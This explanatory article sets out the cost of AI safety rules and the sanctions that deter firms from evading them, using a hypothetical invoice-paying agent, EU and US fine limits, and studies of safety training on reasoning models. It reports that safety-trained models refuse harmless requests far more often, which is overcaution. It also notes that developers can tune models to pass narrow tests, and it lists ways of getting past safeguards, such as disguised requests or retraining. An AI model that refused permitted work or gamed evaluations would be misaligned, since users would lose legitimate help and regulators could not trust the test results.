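# The performance cost of AI oversight and safety rules, and what it takes to deter evasion

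## Constraints on AI, their cost and the ways of breaking them

Governments, AI developers and the companies that use AI limit what AI systems may do and how people may build them. A law can require a person to check an AI's decisions, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and a treaty can cap the computing power used to train new models. Most such constraints require extra money or time, or reduce performance, and an actor who secretly breaks one avoids these losses while others bear them. Whether a rule holds therefore depends partly on how much people lose by following it and partly on what happens to those who evade it.

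The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the terms. Two firms each sell an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that pays suppliers' invoices for other companies. The law requires a person to approve each large payment. Firm A employs reviewers to read and approve the invoices. Firm B tells its customers and the regulator that it does the same, but its software approves the payments and writes an employee's name in the log. Without the rule, each firm would make $100 million a year. Firm A spends $6 million on reviewers and loses another $4 million in business because payments wait in a queue overnight.

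### The cost of obeying

An actor's compliance penalty, c, is the share of output, speed or profit that it loses by obeying a constraint. Firm A loses a tenth of its profit. The penalty includes only losses that the rule adds, so if Firm A would have checked half of the payments anyway to keep its customers' trust, the cost of those checks doesn't count towards c.

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with an equivalent system built without the safety measures. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what its designers and users intend.) Contributors to LessWrong, a major forum for discussing AI safety, caution that the tax often takes the form of developers' time, extra computing or weaker performance rather than money alone. They add that nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system if the tax is zero, and that at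 the maximum tax the safe system is useless, which leaves a choice between an unsafe system and none.

The compliance penalty and the safety tax usually rise and fall together, but a firm can bear one without the other. A firm that voluntarily reviews payments bears a safety tax but no compliance penalty. Filling in a pointless form adds a compliance penalty without improving safety.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance, the expense of developing safety measures, and the delay before release. Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, that doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%. A firm pays for development once, and a large firm can spread the expense over many sales. Lost performance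 recurs with every use, as do the wages of Firm A's reviewers.

### Evasion, ignorance and avoidance

Firm B's conduct is evasion, which means breaking a rule while hiding the breach. The hiding matters to the definition. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter, the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small drug maker in Michigan whose owner had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. Drug law requires the firm's quality staff to review such documents, and nobody had done so. But the owner told the inspectors about the AI agents, and pleaded ignorance of a separate legal duty, to validate the manufacturing process, on the ground that the AI agent had never mentioned it. That is a breach, and the letter contains no evidence of concealment. (The AI was also the least of it. The inspectors found insects and filth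 in the building.)

A firm that evades the rules loses some performance or money even if nobody ever discovers the evasion. This loss is called the evader's handicap, written e. Firm B has to keep convincing false logs, pay the few employees who know about them enough to stay quiet, and turn away customers who would ask to meet the reviewers. If this costs $3 million a year, Firm B's e is 3%.

The last two quantities are the detection probability, p, which is the chance that somebody finds the breach and punishes it, and the sanction, F, which is everything a caught evader then loses. Fines may be a small part of F. In the Michigan case, the FDA mentioned no fine but warned of seizure of the goods, a court injunction, the loss of federal contracts, and the withholding of export certificates and of approvals for new products. For a drug maker, these could well be worse than a fine.

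Firm B could also have escaped the rule lawfully, by moving its business to a country without it or by splitting each large payment into several below the threshold, if the law left that open. This is called avoidance, and the boundary between avoidance and evasion is blurred. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the older legal word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. The paper discusses the European Union's AI Act, and one of its examples is close to Firm B's trick. The Act covers systems that operate with some autonomy, so a firm might add a human who receives the AI's "advice" and in practice always follows it, then argue that the system falls outside the Act. The paper gives a precedent from farming, where seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals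 to produce similar crops that did not count as genetically modified. There was little behaviour to document under the AI Act itself, since firms were still working out their response.

A disputed American case shows how cursory human review can become. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna over a claims system named PxDx. The plaintiffs rely on reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, with its doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A judge let part of the suit go ahead in March 2025. In its answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denied the allegations and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on review in total, whereas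 spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours. A nominal check can therefore save nearly all the time a real one would take, while producing the same signature.

### Two burdens and the gap between them

Discussions of AI rules often confuse how small the burden on those who comply must be with how large the burden on those who evade must be. People who expect a safety rule to hold because compliance is easy have addressed only the burden on those who comply.

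The arithmetic of the invoice firms separates them. Complying leaves Firm A with 100 − 10 = $90 million. Firm B starts from the same 100 and loses 3 to its handicap, plus whatever it can expect to lose to punishment, which is the sanction multiplied by its probability. With a one-in-ten chance each year of losing $50 million, that is another 5. Evading leaves $92 million on average, so evasion pays. The 100 appears on both sides and drops out, and what remains is a comparison of burdens: 10 for the complier against 8 for the evader. A firm that cares only about average profit complies when

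c < e + pF,

with F expressed as a share of the same profit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition without the handicap, and counts the loss of reputation separately from the fine.

A profit-seeking firm decides whether to evade a rule by comparing the cost of complying with the loss it expects from evading, so the absolute size of the compliance cost doesn't determine its choice. It will obey a rule that costs 40% of its profit if it expects to lose 45% by evading, but break one that costs 1% if it expects to lose only 0.5%.

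The two sides of the comparison are linked, though. Suppose inspectors visit Firm B and watch the reviewers at work. To pass, the firm must hire some people and seat them in front of screens. If the inspectors also test whether the reviewers catch planted errors, Firm B has to hire people who read the invoices, and by then it is complying and saves nothing. Better inspection therefore raises the chance of detection and also forces the evader to spend more on imitating compliance.

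The formula also leaves out differences between firms. A cautious owner may fear a rare, ruinous sanction far more than its average cost suggests, while a firm close to bankruptcy has little left to lose. Many people obey rules because they think they should.

The burden of compliance still affects a firm's choices other than evasion. If c is 40%, Firm A may close the service or leave the country, or its owners may press the legislature to repeal the rule. Raising F does not deter lawful avoidance, which carries no sanction, and may even encourage it. Yew and colleagues point out that the AI Act's heavy fines, up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, push firms to satisfy the letter of the law, while the cost of compliance pushes them to get round as much of it as they can. To reduce avoidance, a regulator has to make compliance less burdensome, close the gap in the rule, or persuade other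 countries to adopt the rule.

### The kinds of constraint and the possible evaders

Human approval is one constraint among several, and each has its own typical cost and its own typical breach.

| Constraint | What it involves | What compliers lose | How actors break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Training a model, before release, to behave as its designers intend and to decline harmful tasks | Researchers' time, computing, sometimes ability on other tasks | Skipping the training, or retraining a model to undo it |
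| Safeguards | Limits on what a deployed model will do, such as trained refusals or filters on requests and answers | Legitimate requests that the model refuses, slower answers | Disguising a request, or giving a false identity or purpose |
| Human approval | A person's consent before consequential actions | Wages and waiting time | Automatic approval, or approval without reading |
| Reporting and audit | Records, incident reports and access for inspectors | Staff time, exposure of trade secrets | False or missing records |
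| Limits on development | Pauses, licences or caps on the computing power used in training | Time, and more capable models | Hidden training runs |
| Taxes | Payments to a government on AI, its use or its inputs | Money | Under-reporting, or hiding what the government taxes |

Safety training is part of building a model, while safeguards are limits on the finished product. The two overlap, because training is one way to produce refusals.

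Four kinds of actor might evade these constraints. A developer, the company that builds the model, saves time and computing power by skimping on safety work, which gives it a chance of reaching the market first. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that AI providers often evade strict rules to lower development costs. A business customer, which buys access to a model and builds a service on it, saves wages and avoids delay, as Firm B does. An individual user who gets past a safeguard obtains an answer or an action that the model would otherwise refuse. The user may value this for reasons unrelated to profit, which makes it hard to decide how large a sanction should be. A state that secretly develops AI beyond an agreed limit hopes for a military or economic lead over the states that keep to it. Only other states can sanction it, because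 it has no court or police force above it.

A constraint on AI often affects different people from those who pay for it. A developer pays for a filter once, and users then have to deal with its refusals. Some will try to trick the filter, while others will switch to another product, which is lawful. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. Leike adds that the products differed in other ways too, so the limits may not be the reason.

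### Paying the safety tax or reducing it

The idea that the amount of efficiency sacrificed for safety determines how much coordination a society needs comes mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an early essay on the Arbital site, Christiano distinguished technical solutions, which make safe systems nearly as efficient as unsafe ones, from social solutions, which keep people from using unsafe systems. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe AI, but that it probably could not handle a tenfold gap, because the advantage would compound. Christiano estimated that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the unsafe investors' share of influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even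 a tiny group of defectors would soon matter. Informal pressure might close small gaps, for instance because good engineers prefer to work on projects that they believe help people. These are rough judgements, and the 10% figure is not based on data.

*AI alignment landscape*, a talk that Paul Christiano (2019) posted online, includes the alignment tax in a general map of the field. Contributors to both forums that keep reference entries on the term credit Christiano with distinguishing two options, in which actors pay the tax or researchers reduce it. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, divide the first option into persuading individual actors to pay the tax and helping groups coordinate so that all of them pay it. Reducing the tax means favouring kinds of AI that are already easy to align, or making the existing kinds easier to align.

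In the invoice business, one way to reduce the tax, and so lower c, might be software that sorts the payments so that reviewers spend their time on the suspicious ones. Coordination backed by enforcement raises the other side of the comparison, e + pF. Persuasion changes neither side, but it may make the firm's managers care more about safety for its own sake.

Leike is less hopeful than Christiano about a gap of 10%. Leike writes that in a competitive market, a performance tax of that size might already be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different conditions. Leike is describing a market in which no authority enforces a common standard, so a developer who skips the safety work faces almost no consequences. Christiano assumes at least some social response against unsafe projects. To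 the extent that they disagree, it is about how severe the consequences for evaders will be.

Others doubted that the tax would ever be as small as 10%. In a 2017 Alignment Forum entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two years more if that was shorter. He based this on analogies with space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual price per line. He also expected the people who approve an AI's major actions to become the bottleneck. Christiano's essay argues that human involvement adds proportionally more to the cost as AI gets cheaper. If a task takes a dollar of computing and ten cents of a reviewer's time, the review adds 10% to the cost. If the computing falls to ten cents, the same review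 doubles the cost. A compliance penalty that firms bear easily one year can therefore become far larger within a few years, even if the rule stays the same.

AI may also reduce some of these costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes systems that could run safety evaluations, compile the reports on them, watch for incidents and notify regulators, all of which now takes staff time. The Michigan drug maker had similarly used AI agents to produce the required paperwork. The FDA allowed this on condition that an authorised person review and clear their output, so some staff time is still needed.

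## How large a sanction must be to outweigh the gain from evasion

The inequality c < e + pF shows whether evasion is profitable under a given penalty. A legislature drafting a penalty has to calculate the sanction from the cost of the rule and the chance of catching offenders. The standard method comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 article) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of the same time and money, and it uses no special theories of the criminal mind. In this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

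Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. With probability p the offender keeps Y − f, and otherwise keeps all of Y. A firm that cares only about its average profit values every dollar equally, so U drops out and the expression simplifies to Y − pf.

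### The break-even sanction

Laws often set fines for companies as a share of turnover, which is another word for annual revenue. The sums are therefore easier if c and e are shares of revenue, V, instead of profit. With F in money too, complying is at least as profitable as evading when

pF ≥ (c − e)V,

so the break-even sanction is

F = (c − e)V / p.

Suppose a company has annual revenue of $1 billion. Obeying a rule would cost it 5% of revenue, hiding a breach would cost 1%, and the authorities have a 20% chance of finding and punishing the breach. Evasion would save $50 million and cost $10 million, a net gain of $40 million. Since the company expects to pay the sanction only one time in five, the sanction has to reach five times that gain, or $200 million. That is 20% of annual revenue, or two years' profit if the company's profit margin is 10%.

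The sanction must exceed 1/p times the net gain from evasion, where p is the probability of being caught. This threshold is five times the gain when p is 20% and twenty times when p is 5%. If the authorities caught every offender, a sanction slightly above the gain would be enough.

The break-even sanction also depends on how long the company can evade before anyone has a chance to notice. If it evades for three years before a single 20% chance of detection, the net gain is $120 million and the break-even sanction rises to $600 million, or 60% of a year's revenue. Regular inspection prevents this increase. Suppose inspectors have a separate 20% chance of finding the breach at the end of each year, and the company stops evading once they do. Over three years, it evades for 2.44 years on average, and inspectors have a 49% chance of catching it. Dividing the average gain by that chance brings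 the break-even sanction back to 20% of a year's revenue.

In the formula, p is the firm's own estimate of its chance of getting caught. A company that puts that chance at 5%, when it is really 20%, will evade unless the sanction reaches 80% of revenue. The 20% and 1% in the example are placeholders, and the real values for AI depend on how investigators trace breaches and what it takes to conceal them.

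### What the statutory fines can deter

The maximum fines under the main AI laws are far below 20% of revenue. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets the general limits. The highest, 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, applies only to uses of AI that the Act bans. The maximum is 3% or €15 million for breaching most other duties and 1% or €7.5 million for giving the authorities false information.

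The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents, at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These providers include the companies that build the most capable models. The fines apply to intentional or negligent breaches of the EU AI Act, misleading answers to the Commission, and refusal to let it evaluate a model.

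American states have capped penalties at fixed sums. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage major risks and to report safety incidents. KPMG (2026) reports that Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to the technology trade association CCIA. The RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, and both it and SB 53 apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the software company Eastgate Software. An earlier version of the New York bill allowed up to $30 million for repeat violations, ten times the current maximum.

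If p is 20%, each maximum fine can by itself outweigh a net gain from evasion of up to 20% of the fine. The table shows this limit as a share of one year's turnover, for a company just large enough to fall under the American laws and for a much larger one.

| Law and breach | Maximum fine | Net gain deterred, turnover of 500 million | Net gain deterred, turnover of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned uses | 7% or €35 million | 1.4% | 1.4% |
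| AI Act, most other duties and general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| AI Act, false information | 1% or €7.5 million | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| Earlier New York bill, repeat violation | $30 million | 1.2% | 0.03% |

In the worked example the net gain was 4% of turnover, well above every figure in the table. With a maximum fine of 7% of turnover, the chance of detection would have to be 57% for the expected fine to match that gain. Even certain detection would not be enough if the maximum were 3%, because the company could pay the full fine every year and still profit.

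These are also the most favourable figures for the regulator. They assume the maximum fine, but the Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. The maximum is also a share of a single year's turnover, however long the breach lasted. If the evasion ran for three years before the one chance of detection, a 3% fine would outweigh the net gain only if that gain were below 0.2% a year.

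The American fines are small, but the duties they enforce are also cheap to meet. Publishing a safety plan costs a large developer much less than slowing down its research. Even so, the fines may be too small to deter evasion. If honest incident reporting took $2 million a year in staff time, an expected fine of $200,000 for one violation would not outweigh the saving, and ten violations, each punished separately, would only match it. A company that hides a serious incident also avoids bad publicity and possible lawsuits, which could cost it far more than the report.

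The EU has since added a daily penalty through an amendment published on EUR-Lex and in force since July 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can now charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to obey the Office's orders. This power covers AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It has little effect on a hidden breach, because the payments start only after the AI Office has discovered a problem and issued a decision. Once the breach is known, however, p is close to 1, and a charge of 5% of turnover outweighs any compliance cost below 5% of turnover.

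### Large groups and firms that cannot pay

The AI Act's percentage fines are based on the worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group, as the law firm Freshfields explains for general-purpose models, while the gain from evasion usually comes from one product. The same percentage therefore deters a diversified group more than a company that sells only that product. Suppose a group has a turnover of €50 billion, of which an AI service brings in €5 billion. A fine of 3% is €1.5 billion, or 30% of the service's revenue, and at a p of 20% it outweighs a net gain of up to 6% of that revenue. A company that sells only the same service, with the same €5 billion in revenue, would face a fine of €150 million, which outweighs a net gain of only up to 0.6%.

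Whether fines should vary with the offender's size has long been disputed. The economics of law seems to imply that punishment should match the damage, whoever caused it. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, showed that this principle and its rival, "enough punishment to deter", are both special cases of a broader rule, under which the right punishment can be higher or lower than the damage. The break-even formula follows the deterrence principle, so it matches punishment to the offender's gain. Turnover is a rough proxy for that gain. It works worst for a young AI developer that has little revenue but hopes to win a large market by releasing its model first, because the fine depends on last year's sales while the gain depends on future sales.

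A young company may also be unable to pay. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause has too little reason to be careful, because they cannot lose more than they own. Suppose the company in the worked example could raise only $150 million before going bankrupt. A fine of $200 million, or of $2 billion, would then have the same effect as one of $150 million. If the chance of detection, p, is 20%, the expected loss is $30 million, which is less than the $40 million gain, so no fine will deter the company. p would have to rise to 27%, or to 80% if the gain had run for three years.

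The AI Act limits a start-up's maximum fine to the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, so one with a turnover of €4 million risks €120,000 for most breaches instead of €15 million. The 2026 amendment gave somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, the same treatment for everything except the banned uses. The lower limit protects an honest start-up from ruin over a mistake, but if p is 20%, it also reduces the expected fine for a start-up of this size that deliberately breaks most rules to €24,000 per breach.

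### Losing the market, reputation and the habit of obedience

If a company's break-even sanction is 20% of turnover and the largest fine is 3%, other losses have to make up the remaining 17%, and losing the right to sell could do that. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. A developer that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU would lose up to 25% of its turnover if it were excluded for a year, less whatever it saved by not serving those customers. That loss could exceed the break-even sanction, and even a company without the cash to pay a fine would bear it.

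It is less certain that a developer would take this threat seriously. Withdrawing a widely used model would also hurt the businesses that have built services on it, and they would lobby against withdrawal. In cases that fall under the AI Office's new powers, a company under investigation may also offer to comply in future, and the Office may make that promise binding and close the case. If companies came to expect this, the sanction for a first breach would be close to zero. They could evade the rule until an investigation began and comply from then on, so evasion would be profitable whenever hiding the breach cost less than obeying the rule.

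A manager can be imprisoned even if the firm has no money to pay a fine. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and imprisonment as one of its basic questions. Becker's analysis explains why fines are usually preferable. A fine transfers money from the offender to the public, so society loses almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. With imprisonment, the offender loses years of earnings and freedom, and the public has to pay for guards and buildings.

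Reputational damage is the hardest part of F to quantify because it depends on how customers react, which a legislature can't control. The AI Office must publish the decisions it makes under the new powers, including the company's name and the penalty. A developer that sells to hospitals and banks may lose contracts over such a notice, while one whose customers mostly want a cheap or unrestricted model may lose none.

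Many firms would comply even if evasion were profitable. Becker allowed for this by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the influences on crime, and argued that more "law-abidingness", for instance through education, would reduce offences. In the break-even formula, reluctance to break the law acts as an addition to e. If the managers in the worked example would give up 3% of revenue to obey the law, the net temptation falls from 4% of revenue to 1%, and the break-even sanction falls from 20% to 5%. Modest fines may therefore deter most companies but not the few that care only about profit.

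### Certainty against severity

In the formula, the chance of detection and the size of the sanction are interchangeable. A 20% chance of losing $200 million and a 2% chance of losing $2 billion both cost an offender $40 million on average. Because raising a fine takes less money than hiring inspectors and running courts, Becker concluded that if offenders cared only about the average loss, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously. English-speaking countries leaned toward this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, catching few criminals and punishing them harshly.

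In practice, raising the fine F is not equivalent to raising the probability of punishment p. A company with assets of $500 million can lose only that much, so a 2% chance of a $2 billion fine costs it $10 million on average instead of $40 million. Becker also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, in which case raising F lowers p. A regulator might likewise hesitate to impose a fine that would bankrupt a major employer.

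The offender's attitude to risk, which the U in Becker's expression reflects, also matters. For an offender who dislikes risk, a 10% increase in the punishment deters more than a 10% increase in the chance of conviction. The opposite is true for an offender who likes risk.

Becker's evidence came from two 1960s studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, which used figures from the American states on seven serious crimes, such as robbery, burglary and car theft. In both, crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. Each effect was generally less than proportional, so a 10% rise in the likelihood of conviction went with a fall in crime of less than 10%. Judges had long said something similar, and Becker quotes one British lord's view that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity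 of punishment".

Becker inferred that these offenders liked risk, but other explanations would also fit the figures. Offenders may not know how long the sentences are, or may care little about the last years of a long one. Part of the pattern may also be a statistical artefact. Becker defines the chance of conviction as convictions divided by offences, so a state that overcounts its offences appears to have both a higher crime rate and a lower conviction rate. The studies also concern burglars and car thieves, whereas a company with a legal department knows the exact maximum fine. Economists' experiments on tax evasion come closer to a firm's decision, because the stakes are purely financial.

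For AI rules, a stronger reason to spend money on detection, whatever anyone's attitude to risk, is that closer inspection raises e as well as p, as it did for Firm B. A larger fine does not raise e. If closer inspection raised p from 20% to 30% and e from 1% to 2% in the worked example, the break-even sanction would halve, from 20% of revenue to 10%.

### Rules that lead unsafe providers to stay out

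A different approach is to design the rule so that only companies with safe models want to enter the market. Singh and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They start from an ordinary licensing test with an entry fee. Every test passes some unsafe models by mistake, and an unsafe provider that knows this will apply if the fee is less than the false-pass rate multiplied by the revenue at stake. If the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models and a licence is worth $1 billion, any fee below $50 million attracts unsafe applicants. If one fee bought ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be 40%, and the fee would have to be $400 million to deter them.

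Making the test stricter reduces false passes but also fails more safe models. In one of the paper's simulations, the fee was 15% of the market's value. When the test was too strict, compliant providers had less than a 15% chance of passing, so they stayed away too.

Singh and colleagues therefore replace the pass mark with a bet. The provider pays the fee, which becomes its opening stake, and the regulator runs the model on a series of test cases. After each case the stake is multiplied by

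1 + λ(h − τ),

where h is the model's score on that case, τ is the standard it has to beat, and λ is the size of the bet, which the provider chooses. The final stake determines how much the provider may earn in the market, up to a ceiling. If the model doesn't beat the standard, then on average no bet can increase the stake, so the provider cannot expect to recover its fee and has no reason to apply.

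Suppose the standard requires more than 90% of answers to be correct and the provider bets λ = 0.5. Each correct answer then raises the stake by 5%, and each wrong one cuts it by 45%. After 100 answers, the provider ends up with about five times its fee if 95 were correct, but only a fifth of it if 90 were.

The paper's main theorem is that a mechanism that keeps out every non-compliant provider and attracts every compliant one exists if and only if the non-compliant cases form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any blend of two non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. Otherwise, a provider could pass by splitting requests between two non-compliant models. The paper simulates this with three forbidden patterns of output. A regulator who compared the provider with each pattern separately licensed an equal mixture of all three, but one who also ruled out blends did not. Minimum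 standards for accuracy, or for performance on the worst-served group of people, meet the theorem's condition.

Singh and colleagues also tried the idea on two image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. One relied on the background, a shortcut the imagined regulator had forbidden, and the other had been trained to rely on it less. With a fee of 15 and a ceiling of 250, the compliant model's licence grew to the ceiling, while the non-compliant model never earned back its fee. In a separate test of fairness between two groups, providers at the edge of the forbidden range stayed out. The simpler version of that test may also drive away some providers that only just meet the standard.

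The regulator collects the fee in advance, so an unsafe company cannot escape it through bankruptcy, as it could escape a fine. But every safe company has to pay the same fee, which adds to its compliance penalty and may be more than a small developer can raise. The scheme also requires a regulator with the power to limit what each provider earns, and providers that know fairly well how good their models are. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can tune a model to pass narrow tests even though it remains capable of harm.

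Above all, the test cases have to reflect how the model behaves once customers are using it. A provider that submits a careful model for the test and then sells a cheaper, less safe one is engaging in ordinary evasion. To deter this, the regulator must be able to detect the switch and impose a sanction of at least (c − e)V/p. The same holds for a company that sells its model without applying for a licence and for a state that builds one in secret, except that a regulator cannot fine a state.

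## What safety training and built-in safeguards cost an AI model

Customers notice some of Leike's three taxes far more than others. They notice lost performance immediately, because the model gives worse answers, costs more per answer or refuses reasonable requests. The expense of developing safety measures affects them only through the price. A delay before release means they use an older model for longer, which they may not mind unless a competitor has something better.

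The two less visible taxes, development cost and delay, were modest for early language models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that work would have cost about the same for a model ten times larger, so the share should fall as models grow, although companies tend to put bigger teams on bigger models. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model in three by reusing code and data. Leike doubted that this saving would last, since the same methods stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to grade.

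Lost performance, which Leike converts into extra computing, need not affect every task. If a safer model has to write four answers and keep the best on a tenth of its tasks, computing rises by 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40%, which counts the first answer along with the three extra ones.)

### How safety training changes other abilities

A model's abilities all depend on the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In safety training, the developer shows the model examples of good behaviour, or scores its answers and reinforces the better ones. An adjustment that makes the model more likely to refuse a dangerous request can also change how it translates a sentence or solves an equation.

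OpenAI's InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and question answering. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's later training removed most of the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar early findings for reading comprehension. The most successful remedy in that work, merging the models from before and after the training, still left a slight loss.

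This kind of training can also cause losses that test scores don't show. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that it badly damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. An overconfident model may answer as many questions correctly as before, but its users can no longer tell from its confidence which answers to check.

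The same training also made early models much more useful. Raw GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, often instead of helping the user. People who compared answers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike calls this a negative tax, but notes that the comparison leaves out the effect of refusing legitimate requests. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a large tax, once expected, looks increasingly unlikely. It cites a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that alignment work and advancing AI's capabilities are mutually exclusive. However, the survey measured opinion and provides little evidence about the size of any tax.

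A developer will pay for training that makes a model more helpful whether or not a law requires it, so that training adds nothing to the compliance penalty, c. Only training that customers wouldn't pay for adds to c, and most of that teaches the model to refuse.

### Measurements on reasoning models

Safety training seemed at first to greatly reduce the performance of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. The responses had short, fixed reasoning followed by a flat refusal in one version of the set, and long reasoning about each request in the other. The researchers tested the model on competition mathematics, other mathematics and graduate-level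 science, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With safety training, long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With safety training, short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The run took ten minutes on eight high-end chips, so safety training that needs very little time and computing power can still greatly reduce performance. Results also varied between models. After training on the long-reasoning set, a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 lost only one point on the science test, while another lost eight points and gave no fewer harmful answers.

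The long examples had come from a relative of the DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less reasoning ability when the training examples resemble its own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter model by having it reword the safety examples before training on them. Training on the original short refusals cut its reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the reworded ones, the score fell only to 48.7%, though the safety score was slightly lower, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. On two other sets of examples, rewording recovered a fifth of the lost reasoning score in one case and somewhat over half in the other. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so five rounds of training on a thousand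 may do much unnecessary damage.

By late 2026, the best method had almost eliminated the loss in average reasoning scores. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculated one adjustment that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety adjustment that worked against reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. On DeepSeek's full R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, a general-knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. With rival methods, the 7-billion-parameter model lost between 2 and 5.5 points.

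Some losses don't show up in the averages. The smaller model's score on one of the two programming tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The model's refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and would have reached 47.7% without extra training on harmless examples. Such requests are rare in ordinary use, so most customers would be refused far less often than this, but a toxicologist or a crime novelist might be refused often.

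A developer who skips safety training gains only the performance it would have lost by using the best available method. If that method lowers a model's reasoning score by one point, the incentive to evade is that one point. The 31-point drop in the earlier experiment measures what a developer loses by doing safety training badly.

### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical explanation of why safety training damages some abilities and not others. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Safety training shifts these points, and the developer limits the total shift to a distance B so that the model does not change too much.

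Let α be the angle between the safety direction and the direction of one capability, such as mathematics. If the training changes that capability by k, the largest possible gain in safety is

k cos α + √(B² − k²) sin α.

When the safety and mathematics directions are at 90°, the developer can use the whole shift for safety without affecting mathematics. At 120°, the directions partly oppose each other. A developer who accepts no loss in mathematics (k = 0) then gets a safety gain of B sin 120°, or 87% of the maximum. Giving up a tenth of B in mathematics raises the gain to 91%. Reaching the maximum requires shifting the model straight along the safety direction, which lowers mathematics by half of B. Beyond 87%, each equal increase in safety lowers mathematics by more than the one before.

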